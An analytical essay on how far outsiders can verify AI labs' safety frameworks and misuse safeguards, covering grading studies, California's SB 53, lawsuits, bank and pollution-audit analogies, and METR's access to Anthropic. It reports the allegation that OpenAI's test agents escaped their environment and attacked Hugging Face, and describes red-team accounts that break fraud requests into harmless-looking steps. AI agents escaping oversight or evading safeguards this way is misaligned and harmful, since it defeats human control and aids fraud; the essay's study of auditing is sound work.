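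Anthropic also gave up a contract with the Pentagon rather than allow unrestricted use of its model, because it was concerned about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. The customer was a government rather than a criminal group, but this was a direct test of whether Anthropic would keep to its usage policy when that meant losing a large customer's business.

In the latest example, from 30 November 2026, Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. The company wanted time to protect the model from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as intended. Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few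 months apart.

News reports described the announcement in different ways. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, wrote that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models. Pausing a release does more to prevent misuse in the short term than delaying training, because criminals can't use a finished model that isn't on sale.

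It's hard to say how much the delay cost Anthropic. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company's shares rose on the news, less than two weeks after they first went on sale to the public. Share prices move for many reasons, so the rise doesn't mean that the delay cost nothing. But if investors like restraint, a lab can show it without making a sacrifice, and its behaviour is weaker evidence of what it would do if investors objected.

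OpenAI also lost time in the same race when it paused training in September 2026. The pause is better evidence than a stated willingness to pause. But like Anthropic's delay, it concerned the development of new models, so it provides little evidence of how OpenAI treats a safeguard that annoys paying customers.

Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing despite a real short-term sacrifice, sometimes doesn't, and is sometimes forced by circumstances to act as it does. That seems fair on the public evidence. The cases where it does the right thing make it hard to argue that the labs will never put safety before money.

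They are weaker evidence that the labs' rules constrain them. No published rule obliged Anthropic to delay training for six weeks, and no rule in its main policy obliged it to restrict Mythos. The people in charge chose to do both, and they or their successors could choose differently next year. A rule is supposed to protect the public from criminal use of the company's products even when the company is short of cash or has fallen behind a rival.

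### What the gradings measure

Two groups have tried to compare the labs' promises systematically. Researchers at the first, the non-profit SaferAI, wrote *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, which scores each framework from 0% to 100% on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Firm commitments score higher than phrases such as "may consider". One or two researchers did the first scoring, and two others checked it for consistency.

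The twelve companies had a median score of 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so the labs could improve a great deal without developing new practices. All scored below 25% for stating how much risk they were prepared to accept, and seven scored zero for internal audits.

For its summer 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute used a wider range of evidence on nine companies, collected up to 3 June, including public documents, news reports, safety benchmarks and a survey that five of the companies answered. Seven outside experts gave the companies letter grades in six areas, including safety frameworks. The institute averaged these into an overall score, on a scale where 4.0 is an A. Anthropic received the highest overall grade, a C+.

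| Lab | SaferAI's score for the framework, December 2025 | Future of Life Institute's grade for the framework, summer 2026 | Its overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | B- | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | 21% | C- | 1.32 |
| xAI | 16% | D | 0.65 |

The two gradings produce nearly the same order, but they aren't independent. The institute used SaferAI's indicators and much of its evidence to grade the frameworks, though its own experts did the scoring. SaferAI had also helped the Emirati company G42 write its framework, which SaferAI then ranked third of the twelve, with 24%. The researchers disclose this and publish the reasoning behind every score, so readers can check it.

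The low scores don't necessarily mean that the labs behave badly. SaferAI's researchers acknowledge that a company's practices may be better or worse than its documents suggest, and that the documents alone can't show which. They also score whether a process exists, not how good it is, so a lab could earn points for having a threshold even if it set the threshold so high that no model ever reached it.

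xAI shows how far a document and conduct can diverge. It promised in its framework to share test results, then released its Grok 4 model in July 2025 without the usual report. A draft of the framework had included specific thresholds for dangerous abilities, and Grok 4's hacking skills exceeded them. The final version, published the following month, left those thresholds out. Someone who checked Grok 4 against the final version would not have found that it had crossed any.

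A grade can also go out of date quickly. SaferAI assessed Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, using a method that treats a commitment to pause as part of a good framework. Anthropic replaced that version after the assessment period closed, so the score doesn't reflect the change. The institute's experts reviewed the newer version and criticised it for the change, but still ranked it first.

A better test of conduct would compare each costly decision with the rules as they stood a year earlier, since a company can easily comply with rules it can edit. It would be worth knowing if a lab had released a model that last year's framework would have barred, even if the lab had an excellent reason for changing the rules. Old versions of most frameworks are public, so an outsider could already make part of this comparison, but only the lab knows what its tests found and who argued for a delay.

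### When the law makes a promise binding

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, is the first American law to turn these frameworks into legal duties. It requires large AI developers to publish a framework for catastrophic risks, follow it, and not mislead the public about whether they do. SaferAI's researchers say the maximum fine is $1 million per violation, but that it's legally unclear what counts as a violation.

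Under the law, a lab that breaks its safety framework may have to pay a penalty, which a voluntary promise lacks. The law does much less to limit the lab's other powers, such as changing the framework. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, told Nolan that the law amounts to "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it, "changing it as needed". A lab can probably avoid the penalty by weakening its framework and announcing the change before it does something the old version prohibited.

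The fines are also small for this industry. Suppose, with invented figures, that a lab would gain $200 million by launching a model on time without a safeguard it had promised. If there is a 50% chance that anyone notices the breach, and then a 50% chance that it is clear enough to prove, a $1 million fine has an expected cost of $250,000. To deter the lab, a proven breach would also have to do about $800 million of damage to its reputation. Several violations would raise the total fine, but it would be unlikely to make up that amount.

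A fine can still do more than this suggests, because an official finding that a company broke the law damages it much more than an accusation from a small campaign group, but someone has to bring a case first. When Nolan asked about GPT-5.3-Codex, the attorney general's office said it was committed to enforcing the law but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

New York has passed a similar law, the RAISE Act. Anthropic lists it with SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice as rules that require developers to create and publish frameworks for catastrophic risks. The company sees these rules partly as a success of its own policy, and says the policy's principles helped inform them. If so, Anthropic's policy has contributed to rules that the company can't rewrite.

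The European rules limit labs' freedom more than California's, which mostly let a lab decide what its plan should contain. The EU's AI Act imposes duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risks", and a company can show that it complies by signing the code of practice. Signatories have to give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets specified criteria for managing risk. Because the regulator can compare the framework with those criteria, a lab can't comply simply by following a very weak one.

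Like the frameworks, all of these laws focus on catastrophes, so they are of limited use against ordinary crime. SB 53's threshold is more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and its definition of a framework doesn't cover usage policies. A lab that quietly stopped enforcing its ban on fraud would probably not violate SB 53.

Fines for breaking a promise can also encourage labs to promise less. A company's lawyers will prefer "we may consider additional safeguards" to "we will withhold the model", because the company cannot break the first commitment. Anthropic keeps some of its legal commitments in separate documents, perhaps for good practical reasons, so readers have to work out which of its promises a court would enforce.

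### Suits over safety claims

Older laws against misleading the public may matter more for everyday crime, because they have no threshold of 50 deaths. They can apply to anything a company says to sell its product, including a claim that its safeguards work. Florida's suit over ChatGPT relies largely on this idea. In October 2026, eight more states went to court over allegedly misleading safety claims.

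California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 (ABC News, *California sues OpenAI, alleging AI development lacked adequate safeguards*, 2026). The case concerns OpenAI's own AI agents, which escaped from the company's testing environment in July and attacked Hugging Face, rather than customers who used ChatGPT to commit crimes. The state's allegations are unproven.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that hundreds of agents took part in the attack, which lasted about two and a half days. OpenAI had told the public that it ran such tests under strict control and constant oversight. According to the state, OpenAI had ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents were getting out, and it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face contacted it. The state also says that OpenAI didn't follow its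 internal policies and that it has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

The complaint's title page cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53, possibly because the older laws are better established. They also let the state rely on statements a company made anywhere, so the state doesn't have to prove that a particular sentence in a framework meant what the state thinks it meant.

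The suit matters here because OpenAI says it closely monitors both its testing and the misuse of its products, and outsiders can't see either kind of monitoring. If a court finds that OpenAI misled the public about its tests, people will have less reason to trust its claims about how well it detects criminals. If OpenAI wins, that won't show that its safeguards against criminals work, since the court won't have examined them.

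The state says it sent OpenAI subpoenas and got back little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI may have had legitimate legal grounds for withholding the rest. But if an attorney general who can demand documents struggled to find out what had happened, a customer or a crime victim has very little chance of doing so.

Suits of this kind will probably change how the labs write. Anthropic describes its measures against misuse as "generally effective", a claim that is almost impossible for a court to test. A statement that safeguards block 99% of requests for phishing messages would be much easier to test and far more useful to the public. But a lab that fears being sued has a reason to choose the vaguer wording, unless a law obliges it to publish the figure.

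## What outside checking adds to self-assessment

Anyone who wants to know whether a lab's safeguards stop fraudsters has to rely almost entirely on the lab's own account. The sixth condition is that somebody else can check that account. Other industries have tried outside checking for decades, with mixed results. A few outsiders now have access to AI labs' internal records, but so far they have mostly examined things other than crime.

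### Why self-assessment is weak evidence

A lab that judges its own safeguards has an interest in the result, because a bad score can delay a launch, worry investors or help someone suing it. The lab also chooses what to measure and publish, and outsiders can't correct for those choices because they can't see what it left out.

A lab can mislead people by publishing only its best results, even if every number is accurate. Suppose, with invented figures, that its safeguards block 80% of requests for phishing messages. The lab runs ten tests of 50 requests each and publishes the best result, which will typically be about 88%. Readers conclude that 12% of requests get through, when the true figure is 20%. If they knew there had been ten tests, they could ask for the other nine results. Similarly, if a lab publishes no figure for how many fraudsters it catches, outsiders can't tell whether it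 never measured this or withheld a result it disliked.

Few labs describe an internal check strong enough to offset this. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, the median score for having a dedicated executive in charge of risk was 0%, and only Anthropic documented a similar role in detail.

The labs can reply that they know their systems best. A lab has the conversations, knows which safeguards were switched on, and can repeat a test whenever the model changes. Outsiders with ordinary accounts have none of this and can easily draw the wrong conclusion. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) accept much of this, writing that companies have the access but lack the credibility of a party without a conflict of interest, while outsiders often have the opposite problem.

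Labs know more about their products than outsiders do, which is a good reason for labs to test them and for outsiders to use the lab's records instead of guessing from public information. But that knowledge doesn't reduce the lab's stake in the result.

### TD Bank's unmonitored transactions

Banks, like AI labs, have to find a few criminals among millions of honest customers. American law requires each bank to run its own programme against money laundering, and government examiners check it.

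TD Bank, the tenth-largest bank in the United States, pleaded guilty in October 2024 to conspiring to launder money and to failing to maintain an adequate anti-money-laundering programme. According to the Department of Justice's *United States of America v. TD Bank, N.A.*, the bank deliberately excluded most cheques, all domestic transfers through the main electronic clearing system, and many other types of payment from its automatic system for spotting suspicious transactions. From January 2018 to April 2024, it left 92% of its transaction volume, about $18.3 trillion, unmonitored. Three criminal networks moved more than $670 million through its accounts, one with help from five bank employees.

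A monitoring system can work well on what it sees and still miss nearly everything. Let $m$ be the share of activity that the system covers and $d_m$ the share of offenders it catches there. If offenders are spread evenly, the share it catches overall is

$$d=m\,d_m.$$

With TD Bank's 8% coverage, even a system that caught 90% of the launderers it monitored would catch only about 7% of all launderers. The real figure might be lower, because launderers have good reason to use unmonitored payments. A lab that publishes how well its classifiers perform therefore also needs to publish how much of its traffic they scan.

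The TD Bank case only partly supports outside examination. The bank had examiners throughout, yet the gap in its monitoring lasted more than six years. From 2014 to 2022, it added no new monitoring scenarios, although it knew of weaknesses and was launching new products. The Department of Justice says senior executives put a flat budget and a convenient "customer experience" first.

The authorities were eventually able to establish how large the gap in TD Bank's coverage was, and to act on it. The bank agreed to pay $1.8 billion and accept an independent monitor. Its regulator also limited how large it could grow, a step that *NJ's TD Bank pleads guilty to US charges* describes as rare. The public has no comparable coverage figure for any AI lab, and no examiner has the legal power to enter a lab and calculate one.

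### Who chooses and pays the auditor

An outside auditor helps only if they tell the truth. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested what makes auditors more truthful in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India.

Since 1996, Gujarat had required its more polluting factories to hire a private auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollution and reported to the state regulator. An audit firm could work for the same factory for at most three years in a row, and could lose its licence for an inaccurate report. But factories told researchers that a report cost as little as $200 to $300. That was less than it cost to take the measurements, so some auditors were presumably making them up.

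The two-year experiment covered 473 factories. Half carried on as before. For the other half, the researchers and the regulator made four changes:

1. They assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept that auditor.
2. They paid the auditor a flat fee from a central fund, high enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
3. An independent agency repeated a random 20% of the measurements, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
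4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings agreed with these repeat measurements.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported that a reading was within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just under the limit, where they would look plausible. The changes cut false reports by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. The factories then reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest ones reduced it most.

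Some auditors worked for both groups of factories at once, and they reported more honestly where the new rules applied. The incentives probably caused this difference, because it can't have come from honest and dishonest auditors choosing different groups.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show which one mattered most. They also warn that the results may not apply to other industries. One difference is that pollution has a legal limit and repeatable meter readings, while there is no agreed measure of how well a chatbot resists fraudsters. Still, the Gujarat auditors were professionally qualified outsiders whose rules were strict on paper, and more than a quarter of their reports were false in the factory's favour.

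### A proposal for auditing AI labs

Brundage and colleagues published the most detailed plan for auditing AI labs in January 2026. They define frontier AI auditing as rigorous third-party checking, with deep and secure access to non-public information. The auditor verifies the company's safety and security claims and judges its systems and practices against relevant standards. Unlike the labs' frameworks, the plan explicitly covers fraud, violent crime, child sexual abuse material and non-consensual sexual images.

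The plan has four levels of assurance, which indicate how much confidence an audit can give.

| Level | Length | Access | Independence | What it can still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, with safeguards on and off; a few internal documents | Auditors disclose conflicts of interest | Gaps between documents and practice; concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
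| 2, moderate | Months | Parts of the inner workings of key systems; sampled logs, past incidents, decision records, staff interviews | Accredited auditors with other clients; waiting periods before staff move between lab and auditor | Problems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Several years | All models, and authority to examine anything | Several auditors, paid by someone other than the lab; an oversight body sees full reports | Very sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year |
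| 4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records and unannounced inspections | Several separately chosen teams, probably with government involvement | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level as a minimum for all the most capable systems and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They consider the top two levels infeasible for now and call their cost estimates very uncertain.

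For criminal use, an auditor at the first level could test blocking, because that takes only the product and some time to see whether it helps with a fraud. Testing detection and action requires at least the second level, since only the lab's records show whom it noticed and what it did about them. Even then, the auditor would be assuming that the lab hadn't hidden anything.

The paper warns against what it calls abstraction errors, in which an auditor is right about one part of a company but wrong about the whole. The auditor might examine the best-guarded model while customers can still buy a weaker one, or test a configuration that the lab changes a week later. Anthropic's September 2026 threat report suggests how much this could matter, because the criminal hackers it describes used models other than the heavily guarded Fable.

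Brundage and colleagues want auditors to verify that the system they test is the one on sale. An audit finding should expire automatically when the facts behind it change. If a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors already do. This last rule would partly solve the problem of missing figures, because a lab could no longer benefit from withholding them.

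Several contributors to the plan work for organisations that test AI models or certify products, so they might benefit if audits became common. That doesn't make the plan wrong, and many of its rules would make auditors' work harder. The plan also depends on standards that don't yet exist. If an auditor confirms that a lab detects 20% of the fraudsters using its products, somebody else still has to decide whether that is good enough.

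### METR's work inside Anthropic

Anthropic has since given one outside group, METR, unusually deep access. The company announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that a METR team was getting "employee-like access". IT之家 reports in *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026) that six METR staff have company equipment, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors.

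METR publishes its own findings, and Anthropic can't veto them. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) reports that the company can require redactions only in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how it builds its models. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted material.

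These terms are a clear improvement on an older agreement that let Anthropic block an entire review. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked under that agreement when they wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, and they saw only the company's internal report. Anthropic didn't use its veto or ask for redactions, but readers had to take into account that it could have.

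The first large study from METR's deeper access appeared on 5 November and examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of two and a half people working full-time for eleven weeks, interviewed staff about fifteen times and took no payment. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, though it wouldn't have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3.

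METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens by stating that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other AI developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

Readers can't check METR's reasoning, so they have to trust METR instead of Anthropic. That is still better than self-assessment, because METR has less to gain from a flattering answer and readers at least know that something important is missing.

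METR also compared Anthropic's public and private accounts. In August, the company's public report described a significant speed-up from AI, but less than a doubling. According to Brinsa (2026), *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the private version put the central estimate just under two but said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated that one of the company's main indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

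The public wording matched the private central estimate but left out the uncertainty around it, so it understated how far the acceleration might have gone. Outsiders could not have noticed this from the public report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its models was low, but METR found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

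In an earlier, more critical review in May, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the same risk. Among other problems, the report relied on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* also notes that the report depended substantially on evidence Anthropic had not made public.

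If METR can find problems like these in a report on research speed, a similar team might well find them in a statement that measures against misuse are "generally effective". METR hasn't published a review of that kind of statement. Its list of current work covers model capabilities, the speed of AI research and the risk of losing control of AI systems.

### Government testing and the White House accord

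Government bodies, including Britain's AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, have also tested new models before release, and Brundage and colleagues credit them with finding problems that the developers then fixed. Government testers don't need the lab's money, but they still depend on its cooperation because these arrangements are voluntary.

AISI's work directly tests blocking, because its staff attack the safeguards as a criminal would. It shows much less about detection and action, because a tester who spends six hours breaking a safeguard with the lab's knowledge doesn't find out whether the lab would have noticed a stranger doing the same.

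Brundage and colleagues want private auditors to do most of the auditing, while governments accredit them, set minimum standards and punish bad audits. They argue against governments doing most of it themselves because public agencies struggle to hire enough experts and keep up with new models, and because giving one institution so much control over AI would be risky.

The US government has taken a small step toward outside checking. In December 2026, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic promised to meet a series of deadlines under an accord with the White House (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). By 31 December, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a plan and timeline for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum internal standards for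 those controls and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

The promises are voluntary and include no date by which the auditors must finish. The companies also hire their own auditors, as the factories in Gujarat did. A lab could apparently meet the December deadline with an auditor who looks only at biological weapons or at the behaviour of the lab's own AI agents.

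None of the outside work described here measured how many fraudsters a lab catches, how well its reviewers judge threats of violence, or whether it refers the right people to the police. AISI's fraud scenarios come closest, but they measure how much a model helps with fraud, so they test only blocking. Three other checks could cover more of these steps.

### Test accounts

An auditor could open ordinary accounts on a lab's product and use each one to attempt a complete fraud against an invented victim. The testers would follow scripts based on real cases and break their requests into the harmless-looking steps that fraudsters use. The lab would know that it was being tested, but not which accounts belonged to the testers. The repeat measurements in Gujarat worked similarly, since everybody knew the odds of a check but not when one would come.

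Suppose the auditor opens 200 accounts. The safeguards withhold useful help from 140 of them. Of the other 60, the lab notices 15, and it closes 10 of those before the tester has finished preparing the fraud. In the notation of the six conditions, $b$ is 70%, $d$ is 25% and $a$ is about 67%. The lab's rules cover fraud, so $c$ is 1, and the share of offenders it stops is

$$0.70+0.30\times 0.25\times 0.67\approx 0.75.$$

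These figures are invented, but a real test would produce the same kind of estimate. With 200 accounts, the 95% confidence interval for the overall share would be about 69% to 80%. The interval for $d$ would be wider, about 16% to 37%, because only 60 accounts got past the safeguards. An auditor who mainly wanted to measure detection would need more accounts or better testers.

If the testers are less skilled than real fraudsters, the lab will look better at preventing crime than it is. The auditor could give them tools and rewards like those of the red team in Clymer and colleagues' safety case. Each tester would also need a separate payment card and internet address, or the lab might detect the whole group at once.

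Such testers would break the lab's usage policy and perhaps some laws. Brundage and colleagues recommend legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow established practice, which would help.

Having testers pose as criminals suits fraud better than violence. A tester who convincingly pretends to be planning a shooting will take reviewers' time away from real cases, and could end up with armed police at the door. An auditor would have to run only a few such tests and arrange beforehand for a police contact to intercept any referral. Testers could not legally try to produce child sexual abuse material, so that crime would need a different check.

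### Sampled case files

An auditor could also review a sample of the lab's files on suspicious users, as a panel could for OpenAI's 2025 bans. The sample could cover fraud and stalking as well as planned shootings. The auditor would have to draw it at random from the complete records, because a lab choosing the files could select the cases it handled best. Reviewers would judge each case before seeing what the lab's staff had decided.

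An auditor can't tell from files on banned users which criminals the lab missed. To find them, the auditor has to look at accounts the lab did nothing about, but choosing those accounts completely at random would be inefficient. If one in 10,000 of them belongs to a criminal, a random sample of 1,000 has only about a 10% chance of including any.

It would be more efficient for an auditor to look at accounts that the classifiers scored as slightly suspicious but did not flag. Suppose there are a million of these, and the auditor reads 500 and finds that 10, or 2%, clearly involve crime. The lab has then probably missed about 20,000 criminal accounts in this group, with a 95% range of roughly 11,000 to 36,000. Even this rough estimate would be more informative than a threat report with a dozen hand-picked cases.

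This check can't find criminals whose conversations looked entirely innocent. For instance, the studio behind the fake dating profiles might have scored very low. The auditor would also have to trust the lab to provide complete records, unless the audit was at one of the two highest levels.

### Matching with police and victim data

An auditor needs evidence from outside the lab to find criminals whom the lab's own checks miss. Police could supply the email addresses and phone numbers of people convicted of fraud. A third party would then count how many of them had accounts with the lab, and how many of those accounts the lab had banned before the arrest. The matched accounts would provide the independent list needed for a capture-recapture estimate.

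Neither side should have to hand over its whole list. Cryptographic methods known as private set intersection can reveal how many entries two lists share without revealing the rest. Scrambling the phone numbers before sharing them isn't enough, because there are so few possible numbers that a computer can scramble them all and compare the results.

A match between fraud convictions and a lab's user accounts shows only that a convicted fraudster had an account. He may have used it for something unrelated to the fraud, so someone would still have to review a sample of the matches. Convictions also take years, and by then the lab may have replaced both the model and its safeguards. Arrest records are available sooner but include innocent people.

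Many fraud victims still have the messages that deceived them. A fraud-reporting service could pass these to an outside auditor, who would search the lab's stored answers for the same text. If a long and distinctive message turned up, the lab's product had almost certainly written it, even if nobody knew who the fraudster was. The auditor could then check whether the lab had noticed the account that received that answer. The search would undercount the lab's involvement because it would miss messages the fraudster had rewritten and conversations the lab had already deleted.

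### Privacy, secrecy and cost

All three checks have drawbacks, and loss of privacy is the most serious for the second and third. People whose conversations happened to look suspicious did not agree to let an auditor read them. But the sample is only 500 files, and the auditor could read them at the lab, on a monitored computer, with the names removed.

Matching is more worrying because a system that police use to count offenders could later be used to search people's chatbot accounts. The safest design would give police and the public only totals. A lab that identified an offender through matching could still close the account, but police who wanted to read the conversations would have to go through the courts as usual.

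Labs also have good reasons to keep some of the results secret. Anthropic argues that malicious people could use some of the information behind its safety work. For example, a report showing that testers succeeded most often by splitting a request into ten parts would help fraudsters do the same. An auditor could publish the success rates and give the methods only to the lab, at least until the lab had fixed the problem.

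Outside auditors can also be attacked. METR reported two security incidents in 2026, in which attackers stole a key for using public AI models and later probed its systems for weaknesses. It believes they reached no sensitive information. An audit team that held case files on thousands of suspected criminals would need very good security.

Commercial secrecy is a weaker objection to this audit than it was to METR's report on research speed, because knowing what share of fraudsters Anthropic catches would not help a rival train a better model. But Anthropic can redact customer data, so it could probably make METR remove the details of individual cases. The audit would not be worth much if the totals were redacted too.

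The largest labs could easily afford a second-level audit, so money is unlikely to be their main obstacle, though small developers might find even $300,000 hard to justify. Skilled people are scarcer than money. METR's study of one question at one company took about half a year's work for one person, spread over a small team. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) quotes Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, who thinks expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Checks on criminal use would need people who understand fraud and violence as well as AI, but banks, police forces and insurers already employ many of them.

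### Keeping the auditor independent

An auditor who works closely with a lab may come to share its views. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not. He points to METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. He also argues that METR has too few people and that Anthropic can take away any authority it has.

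METR has some good answers to doubts about its independence. It takes no money from Anthropic for this work, and IT之家 reports that it accepts no donations from AI companies or their employees. Gyges was writing in September, before METR published findings that were awkward for Anthropic. METR also drew attention to how much Anthropic had redacted, which it probably wouldn't have done if it only wanted to please the company.

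The objection about authority is harder to answer because a bank can't dismiss its examiners, whereas Anthropic invited METR in and could end the arrangement. If an auditor's access depends on the lab's goodwill, the auditor has a reason to be gentle even if the lab doesn't pay it. This may not have affected METR's work so far, but outsiders can't see the criticisms an auditor leaves out.

The Gujarat experiment suggests a way to reduce the problem. A regulator or an independent body could choose each lab's auditor and pay a flat fee from a fund that all the labs pay into. A second team could repeat the work on a fifth of the test accounts and files, and the first team could earn more if the results agreed. Auditors who report accurately would then have less reason to worry about upsetting the lab.

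Under METR's arrangement, the lab doesn't pay for the check, but there is no random assignment and there are no routine repeat checks. Nobody knows whether that change in payment alone would have been enough in Gujarat. Brundage and colleagues want progress by the end of 2026 on ways to pay auditors without making them depend on the companies they audit. Under the White House accord, the six companies are supposed to hire their own auditors by the same date.
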